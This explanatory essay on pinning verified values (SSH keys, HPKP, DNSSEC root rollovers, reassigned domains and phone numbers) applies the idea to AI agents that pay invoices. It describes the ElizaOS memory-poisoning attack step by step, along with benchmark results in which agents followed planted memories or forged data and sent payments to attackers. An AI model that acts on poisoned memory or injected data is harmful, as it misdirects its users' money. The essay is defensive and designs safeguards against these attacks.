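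This is stricter than basic TOFU because a person has to approve the first value. The documentation for Trail of Bits' *mcp-context-protector* describes a file of approved configurations and doesn't mention hashes, but the effect is much the same. The program identifies a local server by the command that launches it, and treats even a trivially different command as a new server. As with ssharpd, the user then sees a first-time review with no sign that anything has changed, but this program blocks the server in the meantime.

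Trail of Bits acknowledges that people may stop reading the alerts if servers change often, and suggests having security engineers review changes centrally in that case. Real attacks will probably be a tiny share of the alerts. Kraishan scanned 14,353 servers and found no openly malicious tool descriptions, though the scan would have missed disguised ones.

The changes a hash can catch depend on what data it covers. *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal learning project by jkelly-dev1, tested 20 ways of computing the hash against eight malicious changes. Hashing only the name and description, which users see when approving a tool, caught one or two. Hashing the whole definition caught up to seven. The developer chose the eight changes, so these figures don't estimate the share of real attacks a hash would catch, but they are a good reason to hash everything the server sends.

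None of the 20 methods caught the eighth change. The tool's definition referred to a document on another site for its input rules, and the attacker edited that document, so the definition stayed the same byte for byte. A supplier record containing "see website for current bank details" would have the same flaw.

Without a pin, spotting a bad change may depend on the model. In the same project, one altered tool had a new input that pointed to an outside address. Claude Opus 5 refused to go ahead in all six trials, while GPT-5.6 Terra called the tool in all six, though it never filled in the address. Six trials per model is very few, but a firm that relied on the model's caution could lose that protection by switching models.

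A more serious gap is that a tool's behaviour can change while its definition stays the same. This happened with postmark-mcp, a package that posed as an official tool from the email company Postmark. Postmark says the impostor built trust over 15 versions before adding a backdoor. According to Koi, the backdoor was a single line of code in version 1.0.16 that secretly copied an outside address on every email the agent sent. The line didn't change the tool's description, so a hash of the description would still have matched.

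A user could have caught the new line only by also pinning the code. Kraishan recommends this, but it raises an alarm at every update, and someone then has to read the code to check whether the change is harmless. If the tool runs on the provider's computers, the user never receives the code and so cannot hash it.

The description may also have been false from the start. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare tools' descriptions with their code. They flagged 9.93% of 19,200 tools, and 35% of the 2,214 servers had at least one flagged tool. Many of these were probably careless mistakes, since the most common problem was a description that listed features the code didn't have. But one tool for submitting orders to a trading exchange was described as asking for the user's explicit approval first, and its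 code submitted the order without asking. A user who approved and pinned that description would get no warning, because the description stays the same.

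## What goes wrong when a pinned value changes or changes hands?

A pin that was correct when the firm stored it can fail later, either because its owner changes the value (rotation) or because the value passes to a new owner (reassignment).

Rotations are much better documented than changes of ownership, probably because people complain within hours when a pin blocks the rightful owner. If a pinned value passes to a new owner, the pin still matches, and there may be no visible problem until someone exploits it.

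### How websites came to pin their own keys

When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a *certificate*, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a particular public key belongs to that domain. There are hundreds of these authorities. Ristic (2016) explains in *Is HTTP Public Key Pinning dead?* that any of them can issue a certificate for any site, and that none technically needs the owner's permission. Fraudulent certificates are rare, but an attacker who gets one can impersonate the site.

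Google first dealt with this by building a list of acceptable keys for its own sites into the Chrome browser. The list exposed many fraudulent certificates, but people had to maintain it by hand, so it could never cover the whole web. HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP) was meant to solve that by letting every site set its own pins. The site sends them in a *header*, a line of instructions that the browser reads but doesn't display.

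Until October 2016, Smashing Magazine, a site for web designers, sent a header like this one, with letters in place of the real hashes:

```
Public-Key-Pins:
  pin-sha256="A"; pin-sha256="B"; pin-sha256="C";
  max-age=31536000; includeSubDomains
```

Each pin is a hash of a public key. The max-age is how long the browser must remember the pins, in seconds (here, 365 days' worth), and the last term extends them to every subdomain. On later visits, the browser checks that the site's certificate, or one of the authority's certificates behind it, contains at least one pinned key. If none does, the browser refuses to connect. The standard also requires at least one *backup pin*, for a key the site keeps in reserve in case it loses the one in use.

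HPKP is trust on first use, since a browser has no pins for a site it has never visited. An SSH user who gets a false alarm can delete the stored key. With HPKP, the site's owner chooses the pins and millions of other people's browsers enforce them, so an owner who makes a mistake can't correct it on those machines.

### Four days offline

Biilmann's *Be Afraid Of HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP)* describes how Smashing Magazine made such a mistake when its certificate was about to expire. The site created a new certificate with a new key, D, replaced key A with D in the header, and put the certificate and header online together. From 21 to 25 October, most returning visitors with a modern browser saw a security warning instead of the site.

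Their browsers had stored A, B and C, and the new certificate contained none of them. The new header listed D, but a browser must accept the connection before it acts on the header. The old certificate was no use either, because it had expired and browsers check the expiry date as well as the key.

The solution was to get a new certificate for the old key. According to The SSL Store's *Industry Experts Agree*, this was partly luck, because the web host had kept a copy of the key.

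The site could have avoided the outage by using B or C for the new certificate, if it still had either key, because visitors' browsers already listed both. Or it could have added D to the header at least 365 days before using it, because someone who visited the day before D appeared would have kept the old list for that long. In general, a site has to wait at least as long as the max-age before using a newly added key to be sure of locking nobody out.

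A shorter max-age makes mistakes easier to recover from, but it also weakens the protection. If pins last a week, they expire between visits for someone who visits once a month, so each visit is no better protected than the first.

Like Smashing Magazine, many other sites made mistakes with key pinning. Netcraft's *HTTP Public Key Pinning* reports that in March 2016 fewer than 4,100 certificates in its survey (0.09%) came with the pinning header, and around a third of the sites using it did so incorrectly.

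### Why browsers dropped the header

*Intent To Deprecate And Remove* (Palmer, 2017) gives the Chrome team's reasons for abandoning HPKP. Site owners found it hard to choose a set of pins that would always work, because browsers trust different lists of authorities and the authorities reorganise their keys. A wrong choice could make a site unusable, and false alarms could also teach users to ignore warnings. Few sites used the feature. A scan in August 2016 found the header on only 375 of the million most popular sites, and another 76 used a version that reported errors without blocking anyone.

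Palmer's remaining reason was *hostile pinning*, in which an attacker uses the mechanism against a site that may never have chosen to use it:

1. The attacker breaks into the site's server and makes it send visitors pins for keys that only the attacker holds.
2. The attacker waits while visitors' browsers store the pins, then takes the keys away.
3. The owner regains control of the server, but returning visitors' browsers reject it until the pins expire. The attacker can offer to sell the owner a key.

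Early drafts of the standard would have made this harder by requiring browsers to see the pins for a while before fully enforcing them. Ristic thinks the working group dropped that idea because it wasn't clear how to judge continuity. The final version only suggested that browsers cap the max-age at about 60 days. Neither Palmer nor Helme, a security researcher who had promoted HPKP and later gave up on it, knew of a real case of hostile pinning, but Helme knew of many sites that had locked out their own visitors.

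Several people who replied to Palmer objected. A user called jbash argued that two years was far too short a trial for a technology that might take 10 or 15 to catch on. Ryan Lester, whose company Cyph used HPKP in its product, said the feature had only suited the few sites that particularly needed confidentiality, so low use was no reason to remove it. He suggested restricting it to sites whose certificate authority had confirmed that the owner understood the risks.

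Others criticized the proposed replacement, Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which site owners can look for certificates they didn't request. The logs reveal a false certificate only after an authority has issued it, and nobody may be watching them for a small site. Palmer replied that refusing the connection outright was both the strength and the weakness of pinning, and that most site owners had decided not to take the risk.

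The objectors were right that the logs don't do the same job, and low take-up is weak evidence against a specialised tool. Hostile pinning was the stronger argument for removal, because it endangered millions of sites that gained nothing from HPKP. Apple's Maciej Stachowiak also said Safari would not support the header because sites could too easily lock out their users. Chrome removed HPKP in version 72, and Firefox disabled it by default soon afterwards, according to *consider removal of HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP)*, a Mozilla discussion opened by dbaron.

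The browsers did keep their built-in lists of pins. Stachowiak's reason was that Apple can update its list without having to connect to the site that the pin is blocking. A mistaken pin in a built-in list can therefore be corrected.

The arguments against HPKP therefore apply less strongly to pinning bank accounts. A firm controls its own supplier records and can correct them in minutes. A false alarm also does much less harm. Phillip Hallam-Baker, another participant in the Chrome discussion, pointed out that for most sites going offline is far worse than a loss of confidentiality, but delaying payment of the £640 invoice is less harmful than paying the wrong account.

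Hostile pinning does have a close equivalent, though, in the false first account that makes a supplier's genuine invoices look like fraud.

### Replacing a key in an emergency

In March 2023 the code-hosting site GitHub had to change a pinned value without notice after discovering that the private part of one of its SSH host keys had briefly appeared in a public repository. Anyone who had copied it could impersonate GitHub to users who trusted that key. GitHub had no evidence of abuse but replaced the key as a precaution at about 05:00 UTC on 24 March, according to its post *We updated our RSA SSH host key* (2023).

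Users whose software had stored the old key then got SSH's full warning, including the line "IT IS POSSIBLE THAT SOMEONE IS DOING SOMETHING NASTY!" On a mailing list for Perl developers, one user wrote that he could clear the warning by deleting the stored key, but wanted to know whether GitHub had changed its key or he was seeing an attack. Mottram's *Re: github changed ssh key?* (2023) confirmed the change and linked to GitHub's announcement. By asking, the user took more care than Gutmann found in his two organisations.

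GitHub could not have used the old key to authenticate the new one, because a thief with a copy could have authenticated a false key just as convincingly. Instead, it published the new key on its website and through an API, both of which rely on web certificates rather than the exposed key. Users who followed the instructions could compare the new fingerprint with the published one, but those who just deleted the old key and reconnected were back to trusting on first use. An attacker could expect people to dismiss the warning about the changed key that morning.

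The leak didn't affect GitHub's two other host keys, which were of different types. Users whose software relied on either of them saw no warning and didn't need to do anything. An agent running overnight would have kept working if it had stored one of those keys, but would have stopped if it had stored only the exposed one.

### Announcing the new value under the old one

An owner who can plan ahead can do better by announcing the new value while the old one still works and waiting until everyone has it before switching. The largest example is the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates domain names into the numerical addresses that computers use.

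DNSSEC, a security extension, adds digital signatures to DNS answers. A *resolver*, the server that looks up names for users, can check these signatures to detect forged answers. The chain of signatures ends at a single root key, which every checking resolver must store in advance. A resolver with the wrong root key can't look up any name, so a badly handled change could cut off a large part of the internet.

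The change follows these steps:

1. The operators publish the new key next to the old one, in a list signed with the old key.
2. A resolver that sees the new key with a valid signature starts a timer.
3. If it still sees the new key after 30 days, it adds it to its trusted keys.
4. Later, the operators start signing with the new key.
5. Finally, they mark the old key as revoked, and resolvers delete it.

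If someone stole the old key and used it to announce a key of their own, the 30-day wait would give the real operators time to notice and respond before resolvers trusted the thief's key.

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the DNS, planned the first change of the DNS root's key for October 2017 and postponed it by a year. At the time, some 6–8% of the resolvers that reported their trusted keys still lacked the new one. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, call the reports noisy and note that some resolvers reported keys that had never existed for the root. Müller, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Roll Roll Roll Your Root*, linked many of the outdated reports to one VPN product, and the number of outdated reports fell after its maker released updates. ICANN used the extra year to contact software developers and network operators.

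The change on 11 October 2018 went fairly well, and ICANN called it "an overwhelming success". APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, measured the effect with tests placed in online adverts. Its paper *Analyzing the KSK roll* (2018) estimates that the change affected 0.2–0.3% of internet users, across 35 networks. APNIC couldn't confirm that the change caused every drop in traffic it saw. But the Irish provider Eir had a widely reported DNS outage at the time, and on 13 October the adverts reached less than half the usual number of Eir's users.

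Müller and colleagues tracked 35,719 resolver addresses and found 970 that validated correctly before the change and failed afterwards. They could measure recovery for 359 resolvers, of which 218 were working again within an hour and only 3 never recovered.

Someone locked out by a pin will often remove it, because that is the quickest repair. Three of APNIC's 35 networks apparently restored service by turning the signature check off, and hadn't turned it back on by 17 October. A firm whose agent blocks genuine invoices will be tempted to remove the agent's pins too.

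Removing the old key was also harder than expected. Verisign's *Unexpected Effects of the 2018 Root Zone KSK Rollover* reports that after the revocation in January 2019, requests for the root keys at Verisign's servers rose to 1.15 billion a day, 75 times the level before the key change. Müller and colleagues reproduced floods of requests with a common resolver program that had the old key but not the new one. In July 2026, Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still had the revoked key.

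The second change was on 11 October 2026. This time the operators had published the new key in the root zone 21 months in advance, and more than 95% of reporting resolvers had it by July. Four days after the change, ICANN said it had finished as planned, with reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS. ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major disruption, though one administrator reported that older Ubuntu mail servers could no longer look up signed domains and had left email undelivered.

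One of the affected systems was a home router. Niiranen (2026), in *ASUS missed the key*, found that the latest firmware for his ASUS model, released on 31 August, contained only the old root key. He had switched on the router's signature check, so it rejected valid answers. Reddit's main page loaded and its images didn't, because the router still had some answers in its temporary store and had to look up others afresh. Nothing about this looked like a key problem to an ordinary user. (The check seems to be off by default on ASUS routers, so most owners probably noticed nothing.)

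Long notice didn't help Niiranen because his router's DNS software relies on manufacturers to supply new root keys through updates, and ASUS hadn't done so. Müller and colleagues had already named keys written directly into software as one of the main obstacles in 2018, and recommended managing them centrally. An agent has the same problem if someone has copied a supplier's account number into its instructions. Even if the firm updates the supplier's record correctly, the agent will still pay the old account.

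Bank accounts need a modified version of the procedure because an account number, unlike a key, can't be used to sign anything. The closest equivalent is for the supplier to give notice through a contact already in the firm's verified record and keep the old account open for a month or two. The firm can then pay the £640 to the old account while it confirms the change. A fraudster has good reason to give sudden notice that the old account has already closed, because that removes this option.

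### When the value goes to someone else

Since a reassignment sets off no alarm, what matters is how much the new owner can do with the value.

Phone numbers are the clearest example of a pinned value changing hands, because phone companies routinely reissue them. In 2021, Kevin Lee and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University sampled 259 numbers that two large American carriers were offering to new customers. Of these, 171 (66%) were still tied to existing accounts at popular websites, and a new subscriber might be able to take over those accounts. For 100 of the numbers, linked login details had also leaked online. An attacker who had both a leaked password and the number that receives the login codes could log in.

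Lee and Narayanan also obtained 200 recycled numbers and monitored them for a week, during which 19 received sensitive calls or messages meant for a previous owner, such as login codes. This shows that other people's records often remain out of date after a number is reassigned. The result doesn't measure how likely any particular supplier is to lose its number, because the researchers started with numbers that people had already given up.

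The risk is greater with domains because an attacker can choose which one to take over. When a registration lapses, anyone can buy the name. The registry for .mobi domains had moved its WHOIS service, which shows who has registered a domain, to a new address and let the old domain expire. In 2024 researchers at watchTowr, a security company, bought the old domain for about $20. Many programs still had it written into them, and within days more than 135,000 systems had sent the researchers about 2.5 million queries.

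Some of those systems belonged to certificate authorities, which at the time could use WHOIS to find an email address for approving a certificate. The researchers set their server to give their own address as the contact for microsoft.mobi, and the authority GlobalSign offered to send its approval email there. They stopped there, but they could probably have obtained a valid certificate for a Microsoft domain. Every browser would then have accepted it as proof that they controlled the domain, because of one out-of-date pin.

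Helme describes a similar near miss from 2017. Several domain names used by the servers that direct traffic for all .io addresses became available for anyone to register, and a researcher noticed before an attacker did.

Storage addresses can lapse too. In a study published in 2025, watchTowr registered the names of about 150 storage areas on Amazon's cloud service that other organisations had used and then deleted. Over about two months, the addresses received more than 8 million requests, including requests for software updates, from machines still following instructions that had been correct years earlier. The researchers could have answered with malicious software, though we can't tell from the count how many machines would have installed it.

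In January 2025, Truffle Security showed that someone who buys a failed company's domain can get into its former employees' accounts on other services. Many online services let staff sign in with a Google account and identify them by their email address. Truffle's Dylan Ayrey bought the domain of a failed start-up, recreated its former employees' email accounts, and used them to log in to services including Slack, Zoom and a personnel system that held tax documents. He found more than 100,000 domains of failed start-ups for sale.

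Google also sends each service an account number that doesn't depend on the email address, and recommends using it. A recreated account gets a different number, so a service that checked it would have rejected Ayrey. But an engineer at one large service told Truffle that the number seemed to change in about 0.04% of logins, which would lock out some genuine users every week. If that is right, services were accepting the risk that an address had been reassigned to avoid rejecting genuine users whose number had changed.

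HPKP could have caught some changes of this kind. In the Mozilla discussion, one participant argued that it was most useful for protecting existing users when a domain changes owner. The buyer gets the domain but not the previous owner's private key, so a browser that had pinned the key would refuse the connection. The participant suggested a button that would delete all the data stored for the site and warn that the owner might have changed before letting the user continue. Similarly, if a supplier's domain stays the same but everything else about the supplier changes, an agent could start again as if the supplier were new.

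### What a verified record needs besides the value

A record that contains only a name and an account number isn't enough to handle either problem. The first thing to add is a stable identifier that doesn't pass from the party to anyone else. For a British supplier this could be its company registration number, which stays the same when the company changes its name, bank or website. Anyone can copy a registration number onto an invoice, so it doesn't prove who sent it. But filing all the supplier's details under that number prevents "Harbour Print Services" from getting a second record with a new account. The firm can also look up the number when a domain or phone number has changed hands.

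Each value also needs an expiry date, after which the agent must have it rechecked. Suppose, for illustration, that a phone number has a 5% chance of changing hands each year. After five years without a check, the chance that it has changed hands is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. With yearly checks, the chance that it has changed hands since the last check never exceeds 5%.

How soon a pinned value should expire depends on how often the firm gets other evidence that it is still correct. A supplier that acknowledges a payment each month is in effect confirming its account number each month. Nobody confirms the phone number in the contract, and the firm may not have called it since signing. The firm would use that number to check a suspicious change of bank details, so it should probably expire sooner than the account number. In the United States, a firm can also check the number against a national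 database of reassigned numbers. The query includes the date the firm last knew the number was right, so the record has to contain that date.

A spare value, verified in advance, lets work continue when the main one fails. GitHub's other two keys did this, and so do HPKP's backup pins if the owner keeps the keys safe. IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024) describes a standby period of nearly two years for the new root key. For the supplier, the most useful spare is a second contact, such as the mobile number of a named person in its accounts department. A second bank account is less useful, since few small suppliers have one and it gives a fraudster another target. The spare should not depend on the same thing as the main value. For example, two email addresses at one domain both fail if the domain lapses.

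Finally, the record needs a recovery route, an agreed way to replace a value when the old one can no longer be used to confirm the new one. Smashing Magazine had none and depended on a copy of a key that its host happened to have kept. The firm might require someone to visit the supplier, or to reach a director through contact details found independently of the invoice and the old record. This will be slow but should rarely be needed. The recovery route must also be at least as hard to abuse as the ordinary check, because a fraudster who can't match the pinned account will claim that the supplier has lost access to it.

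## Where should an agent keep verified values, and who may alter them?

A verified record protects the £640 payment only if whoever sent the invoice can't alter that record. Strangers can often write to the agent's own memory, even though it's the obvious place to keep the record.

*Memory* here means text that an agent saves in one session and reads in a later one. Software picks the entries that seem relevant to the new task and puts them in the model's context, next to the user's request. An entry might be "The owner likes deliveries before noon" or "The supplier's account number ends in 678." A model usually writes these entries, often after reading emails, web pages and invoices from outside.

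### A false memory that redirected a transfer

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, attacked ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. ElizaOS kept a single conversation history for all its users on all platforms. The attack worked like this:

1. On the chat service Discord, the attacker sent the agent a message containing invented earlier exchanges, in the format ElizaOS used for its own history. They directed transfers to the attacker's address. The message ended with a harmless question about flowers.
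2. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message.
3. On X, a different user asked the agent to transfer some cryptocurrency.
4. The software added the saved history to the model's context, and the agent sent the money to the attacker.

The transfer used test currency, so nobody lost anything. The same researchers had earlier got the agent to send a small amount of real currency just by asking for it in a reply on X. Marking such replies as untrusted data stopped the simple request but not the attack through memory.

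To measure the problem more widely, the researchers built CrAIBench, a benchmark with more than 150 tasks and 500 attack cases. In the main test, they ran 564 memory attacks against four models. They inserted each false entry directly into the text the model received as retrieved memory, so the results measure how often a model acts on a false memory, not how easily an attacker can plant one.

Each model ran under three sets of standing instructions: a default, one that warned about risky content in memory, and one that required the user's explicit confirmation before any transaction. The table pools the published results across the benchmark's three groups of tasks.

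| Model | Attacks that succeeded: default | With a security warning | With a confirmation rule | Ordinary tasks completed: default / confirmation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 93% | 92% | 62% | 90% / 13% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 77% | 48% | 90% / 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 78% | 64% | 46% | 76% / 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 75% | 51% | 40% | 93% / 75% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 followed about 2% of the attacks when they arrived as prompt injections, but 75% when they arrived as memories. The wording may explain some of that gap, because the researchers wrapped the prompt injections in a conspicuous "important message" and introduced the memories with a neutral phrase. Still, a model that usually resists malicious instructions on web pages may still follow them when they appear in its own notes.

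The confirmation rule cut GPT-4o's completion rate on legitimate tasks from 90% to 19%, probably because nobody in the test was there to answer when it asked. A model that stops and waits doesn't complete the attack either, so much of the apparent protection that makes this rule look like the best of the three may just be inactivity. Asking the user also has a weakness that the table doesn't capture. According to d'Oleire Uquillas, in *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, the agent would ask for permission but still offer the attacker's address as the default, leaving the user to notice that it was wrong.

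Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the desired behaviour, did much better. Patlan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on about 5,200 examples, some of them with planted memories. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 85.1% to 1.7% (two of 121), and the model still completed 87% of its ordinary tasks. But all the tasks were single-step, and the attacks were not adapted to the trained model.

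### Are newer agents any better?

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released by spring 2026, using documents written to make an assistant save a false memory about its user. When the model controlled its own memory and the false memory was meant to change the agent's later actions, the share of documents that planted the memory ranged from 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97% for GPT-5.4. Once a false memory was in the context for a related task, the models acted on it in 60–89% of cases, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 60%.

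The best set of warnings cut planting to 2.5% or less for all six models. But an attack adapted to those warnings succeeded 37.5% of the time on Kimi-K2.6.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems, mostly using GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers added a malicious instruction to a single tool result, then gave the agent ordinary tasks in new sessions. In the banking tasks, the instruction was to send $10 to a particular account. In 15–46% of runs, depending on the memory system, the agent carried out the instruction in at least one later session. After the researchers refined the wording, the range rose to 30–71%. In a harder test, with mixed tasks and about 50 unrelated conversations already in memory, it was 0–45%.

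An agent that obeyed the instruction in the false memory sometimes saved a new entry recording that it had done so, which made the instruction look like established practice. Deleting the original entry would leave the new ones in place.

Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may resist more of these attacks. Filters don't yet stop all of them. *MemPoison* (2026) found that defences applied when an agent saves a memory become much less effective once attacks go beyond simple corruption, and *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing prompt injection defences only partly cover memory attacks.

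Memory would be a poor place for account numbers even if nobody attacked it, because memory systems summarise, merge and select text. In tests by Yang and colleagues, one system, Mem0, kept some version of the planted text in only 61% of runs. Another, Graphiti, almost always stored it but retrieved it for only a third of later tasks. That helps when the text is malicious, but the same processing could lose a genuine account number or change a digit.

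### People who copy from their payment history

People have a similar problem with lists of past payments. A wallet address on Ethereum and similar blockchains is a string of 40 hexadecimal digits, so users often copy it from their recent transactions. In *address poisoning*, an attacker watches for a payment, generates an address with the same first and last digits as the recipient's, and adds it to the payer's transaction history.

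An attacker can put a lookalike address in a payer's transaction history by sending the payer a tiny sum from it. Another method uses a feature of common tokens that lets anyone record a transfer of zero from someone else's wallet. The second method may be more dangerous, because the victim appears to have paid the lookalike before.

*Blockchain Address Poisoning* (Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues, 2025) counted 270 million attempts against 17 million addresses on two blockchains between July 2022 and June 2024. Only 6,633 transfers went to the attackers, but they were worth at least $83.8 million. On Ethereum about one attempt in 10,000 worked. The attack still paid well because an attempt cost roughly a dollar and a success brought in about $46,000 on average.

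A later count covers more tokens but only Ethereum. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found about 56 million attempts from November 2022 to May 2025, and 4,209 transfers to attackers worth about $166 million in total. Two transfers made up about $90 million of that. The token's issuer froze one, worth $20 million. The thief returned the other, worth about $70 million, according to a Cointelegraph report that Tsuchiya and colleagues cite.

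The victim of the $70 million theft first sent a small amount to the correct address, possibly as a test. The attacker saw the payment, learned which address to imitate, and planted a lookalike a few minutes later. About an hour after that, the victim sent the large sum to the lookalike address.

Poisoning attempts have probably become more common since a December 2025 upgrade cut Ethereum's fees. Etherscan's *Address Poisoning Attacks Are Rising on Ethereum* reports that transfers of less than a cent in USDT, a token pegged to the dollar, rose from 4.2 million in the 90 days before the upgrade to 29.9 million in the 90 days after, though not all of these were poisoning.

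An exact comparison in software catches a lookalike only if there is a trusted copy to compare it with. An agent told to "use the address we paid last time" could pick up a planted lookalike. Etherscan and Tsuchiya et al. both suggest that users keep a separate list of trusted addresses, and an agent needs one for the same reason.

### A store the model can read but not write

The firm should keep its verified records in a database separate from the agent's memory and give the agent a read-only login. An instruction not to edit records is much weaker, because a persuasive message might override it.

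Read-only access still isn't enough. The model could read the right account number and put a different one in the payment request, either because of a false memory or through a copying error. The payment tool should therefore not accept an account number at all. The model names the payee, and ordinary code fills in the rest:

```
pay(payee="supplier 114", amount=640.00, invoice="HP-0312")
```

The code looks up supplier 114 in the store and pays the account listed there. An account number from an invoice, a memory or a payment history can't redirect the money because the request has no field for an account number. This also reduces the need to track where each value in the model's context came from, at least for payments.

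People need a way to change the records, but every change should require a specified kind of evidence and approval from someone other than the person or program that proposed it. The approver should use a login that the agent can't reach. An agent that controls a browser on the bookkeeper's computer, for example, might be able to press the approve button itself. The store should also keep old values, so that the firm can reverse a bad change and work out which payments it affected.

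Patlan and colleagues discuss a fixed list of approved addresses but prefer to train models to better understand their responsibilities, partly because a list is awkward for people who often pay new addresses. That objection is reasonable for a trading agent but weak for a firm that pays the same 40 suppliers every month. Their trained model still followed two of the 121 planted memories, whereas code that looks up the account would ignore any memory that gave a different one.

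CrAIBench didn't test such a list, so the case for it is based on how the code works, not on measurements. The list also wouldn't stop attacks that change something other than the recipient, such as which token to buy.

### The record for supplier 114

With invented details, the record for Harbour Print Ltd, the supplier in the invoice case, might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
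| Record name | Supplier 114 | The only way the model can refer to this payee |
| Legal identity | Harbour Print Ltd, company number 99999999 | Stays the same if the supplier changes its bank, phone or website |
| Open orders | PO-2291 | Lets the code match an invoice to this record |
| Account | 00-11-22, 12345678 | The code pays this account |
| How verified | 3 December 2024: bookkeeper called the number in the signed contract, and the supplier read out the account | Shows how strong the original check was |
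| Last confirmed | 27 November 2026: supplier acknowledged the 24th payment | Later evidence that the account is still right |
| Recheck account by | 27 May 2027 | Limits how long an old value stays in use |
| Main phone | 01632 960114, from the contract; last answered 9 June 2026; recheck by 9 June 2027 | Used to check proposed changes |
| Spare contact | 07700 900114, mobile of the supplier's accounts manager; confirmed 9 June 2026; recheck by 9 June 2027 | Works if the main line fails |
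| Evidence for a change | A call that the firm makes to a stored number | Prevents an email from being enough |
| Who may change it | Anyone may propose; the bookkeeper checks; the owner approves | Separates the proposal from the approval |
| Recovery route | Visit the supplier's premises | Used if neither phone number works |
| Proposed change | None | Holds a new value that the code can't yet pay |
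| Earlier values | None | Keeps replaced accounts, with dates and approvers |

The record has no free-text notes field, because someone might paste part of a supplier's email into one, and the model would then read that unverified text as part of a trusted record.

### What happens when the invoice tries to change the account

The December invoice arrives with a new account, 00-33-44, 87654321.

1. The model reads the invoice and asks to pay £640 to supplier 114.
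2. The payment code checks that order PO-2291 belongs to supplier 114. It also searches the invoice for anything that looks like a sort code and account number, and compares what it finds with the record.
3. The numbers differ, so the code holds the payment. It enters the new account as a proposed change, with a link to the email it came from.
4. The bookkeeper calls 01632 960114, the number in the record.
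5. If the supplier says it hasn't changed banks, the bookkeeper rejects the change and warns the supplier that someone may be in its mailbox. The firm then pays the stored account.
6. If the supplier confirms the change, the bookkeeper records the call and the owner approves. The code makes the new account active and moves the old one to "earlier values".
7. The agent repeats its original request. The request is the same as before, but the code now pays the new account.

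The invoice might include a claim that the firm's accounts team has already confirmed the change by phone. Even if the model treats this claim as true, it cannot record a call, because only the bookkeeper can do that.

The comparison in step 2 could fail, for instance if the new number appears only in an image the code can't read. The code would then pay the stored account, so a fraudster would gain nothing. If the supplier really had closed that account, the bank should return the money and the invoice would be paid late.

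Hidden text in the invoice might make the agent save a memory that supplier 114 has a new account. In January the model may repeat the false number in an email or summary, but it still can't send money to that account. A false memory could do more harm if the fraudster is already an approved supplier, such as supplier 207, because it could make the model name 207 as the payee. The order check in step 2 catches this unless the fraudster also has an open order. The code should also enforce the £1,000 limit and refuse to pay the same invoice twice, since the model still chooses the amount.

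### What the store costs

The agent can't pay a new payee until the payee is in the store. If the firm takes on six suppliers a year and each check takes 15 minutes, the checks take an hour and a half a year. An agent that shops for a household might meet a new seller every day, and its owner would soon tire of approving them. The owner might be tempted to let the agent add payees itself, but then the agent could create a record for "Harbour Print Services" from nothing more than an invoice.

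A store protects outdated values as firmly as current ones, so passing a recheck date should have consequences. When an account's date passes, the code should hold the next payment until someone rechecks the account details. When a phone number's date passes, a call to it should no longer count as evidence. The dates should be spread over the year, because if 40 records expire in the same week, staff may well extend all the dates without calling anyone.

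**A store of verified records is a target for intruders and insiders.** Patlan and colleagues also tested an attacker who could write directly to an agent's database. They added an instruction to redirect all future transfers, and the agent sent test currency to the attacker even though the user had given the correct address. Changing a supplier's account number in a store of verified records would likewise redirect every later payment to that supplier, without any suspicious message for the agent to notice. The supplier's next genuine invoice would then look fraudulent because it wouldn't match the record, as would happen if the first account recorded had been false.

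The firm can reduce this risk by using the old contact details to tell the supplier about every change, and by waiting a few days before paying a new account. It can also compare the store each night with a copy that the database administrator can't edit. If its bank allows it, the firm could give the agent a login that can pay saved payees but not add new ones, so that an intruder would have to change the bank's list as well.

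Requiring two people to approve a change makes it harder for a dishonest bookkeeper to redirect payments alone, unless the owner approves every request without checking it. If the owner of a very small firm is also the bookkeeper, the second approval has to come from someone outside the firm, such as its accountant.

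## How can an agent tell where a value in its context came from?

The payment code for supplier 114 takes the account number from the firm's verified records, so a misread email can't redirect that payment. Many other actions, such as replying to an email, opening a link or proposing a new account for the bookkeeper to check, have no such record, so the agent uses a value from its context. Whether it should use that value depends on who supplied it, and a language model can't reliably work that out by reading the context.

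An email tool often passes a message to the model in JSON, a text format in which every value has a named field:

```
{"sender": "accounts@harbourprint.example",
 "subject": "Invoice HP-0312",
 "body": "Please find our invoice attached ..."}
```

The mail service fills in the sender, and whoever wrote the email fills in the subject and body. Ordinary software keeps these apart because it follows exact rules about where each field ends. A model receives the record as a single stream of text and has to infer the boundaries. If part of the body looks enough like the start of another email, the model may treat it as a separate email from a sender the attacker chose.

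### Forged data instead of forged instructions

In an *agent data injection* attack, the agent carries on with its user's task but uses false data supplied by an attacker. The more familiar kind of prompt injection gives the agent a new task. Choi, Kim and colleagues named the attack in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026). Suppose the owner tells the agent to consider new bank details only if they come from the supplier's accounts manager. A stranger's email could include text that the model mistakes for a separate message from that manager, and the agent would break the owner's rule while appearing to follow it.

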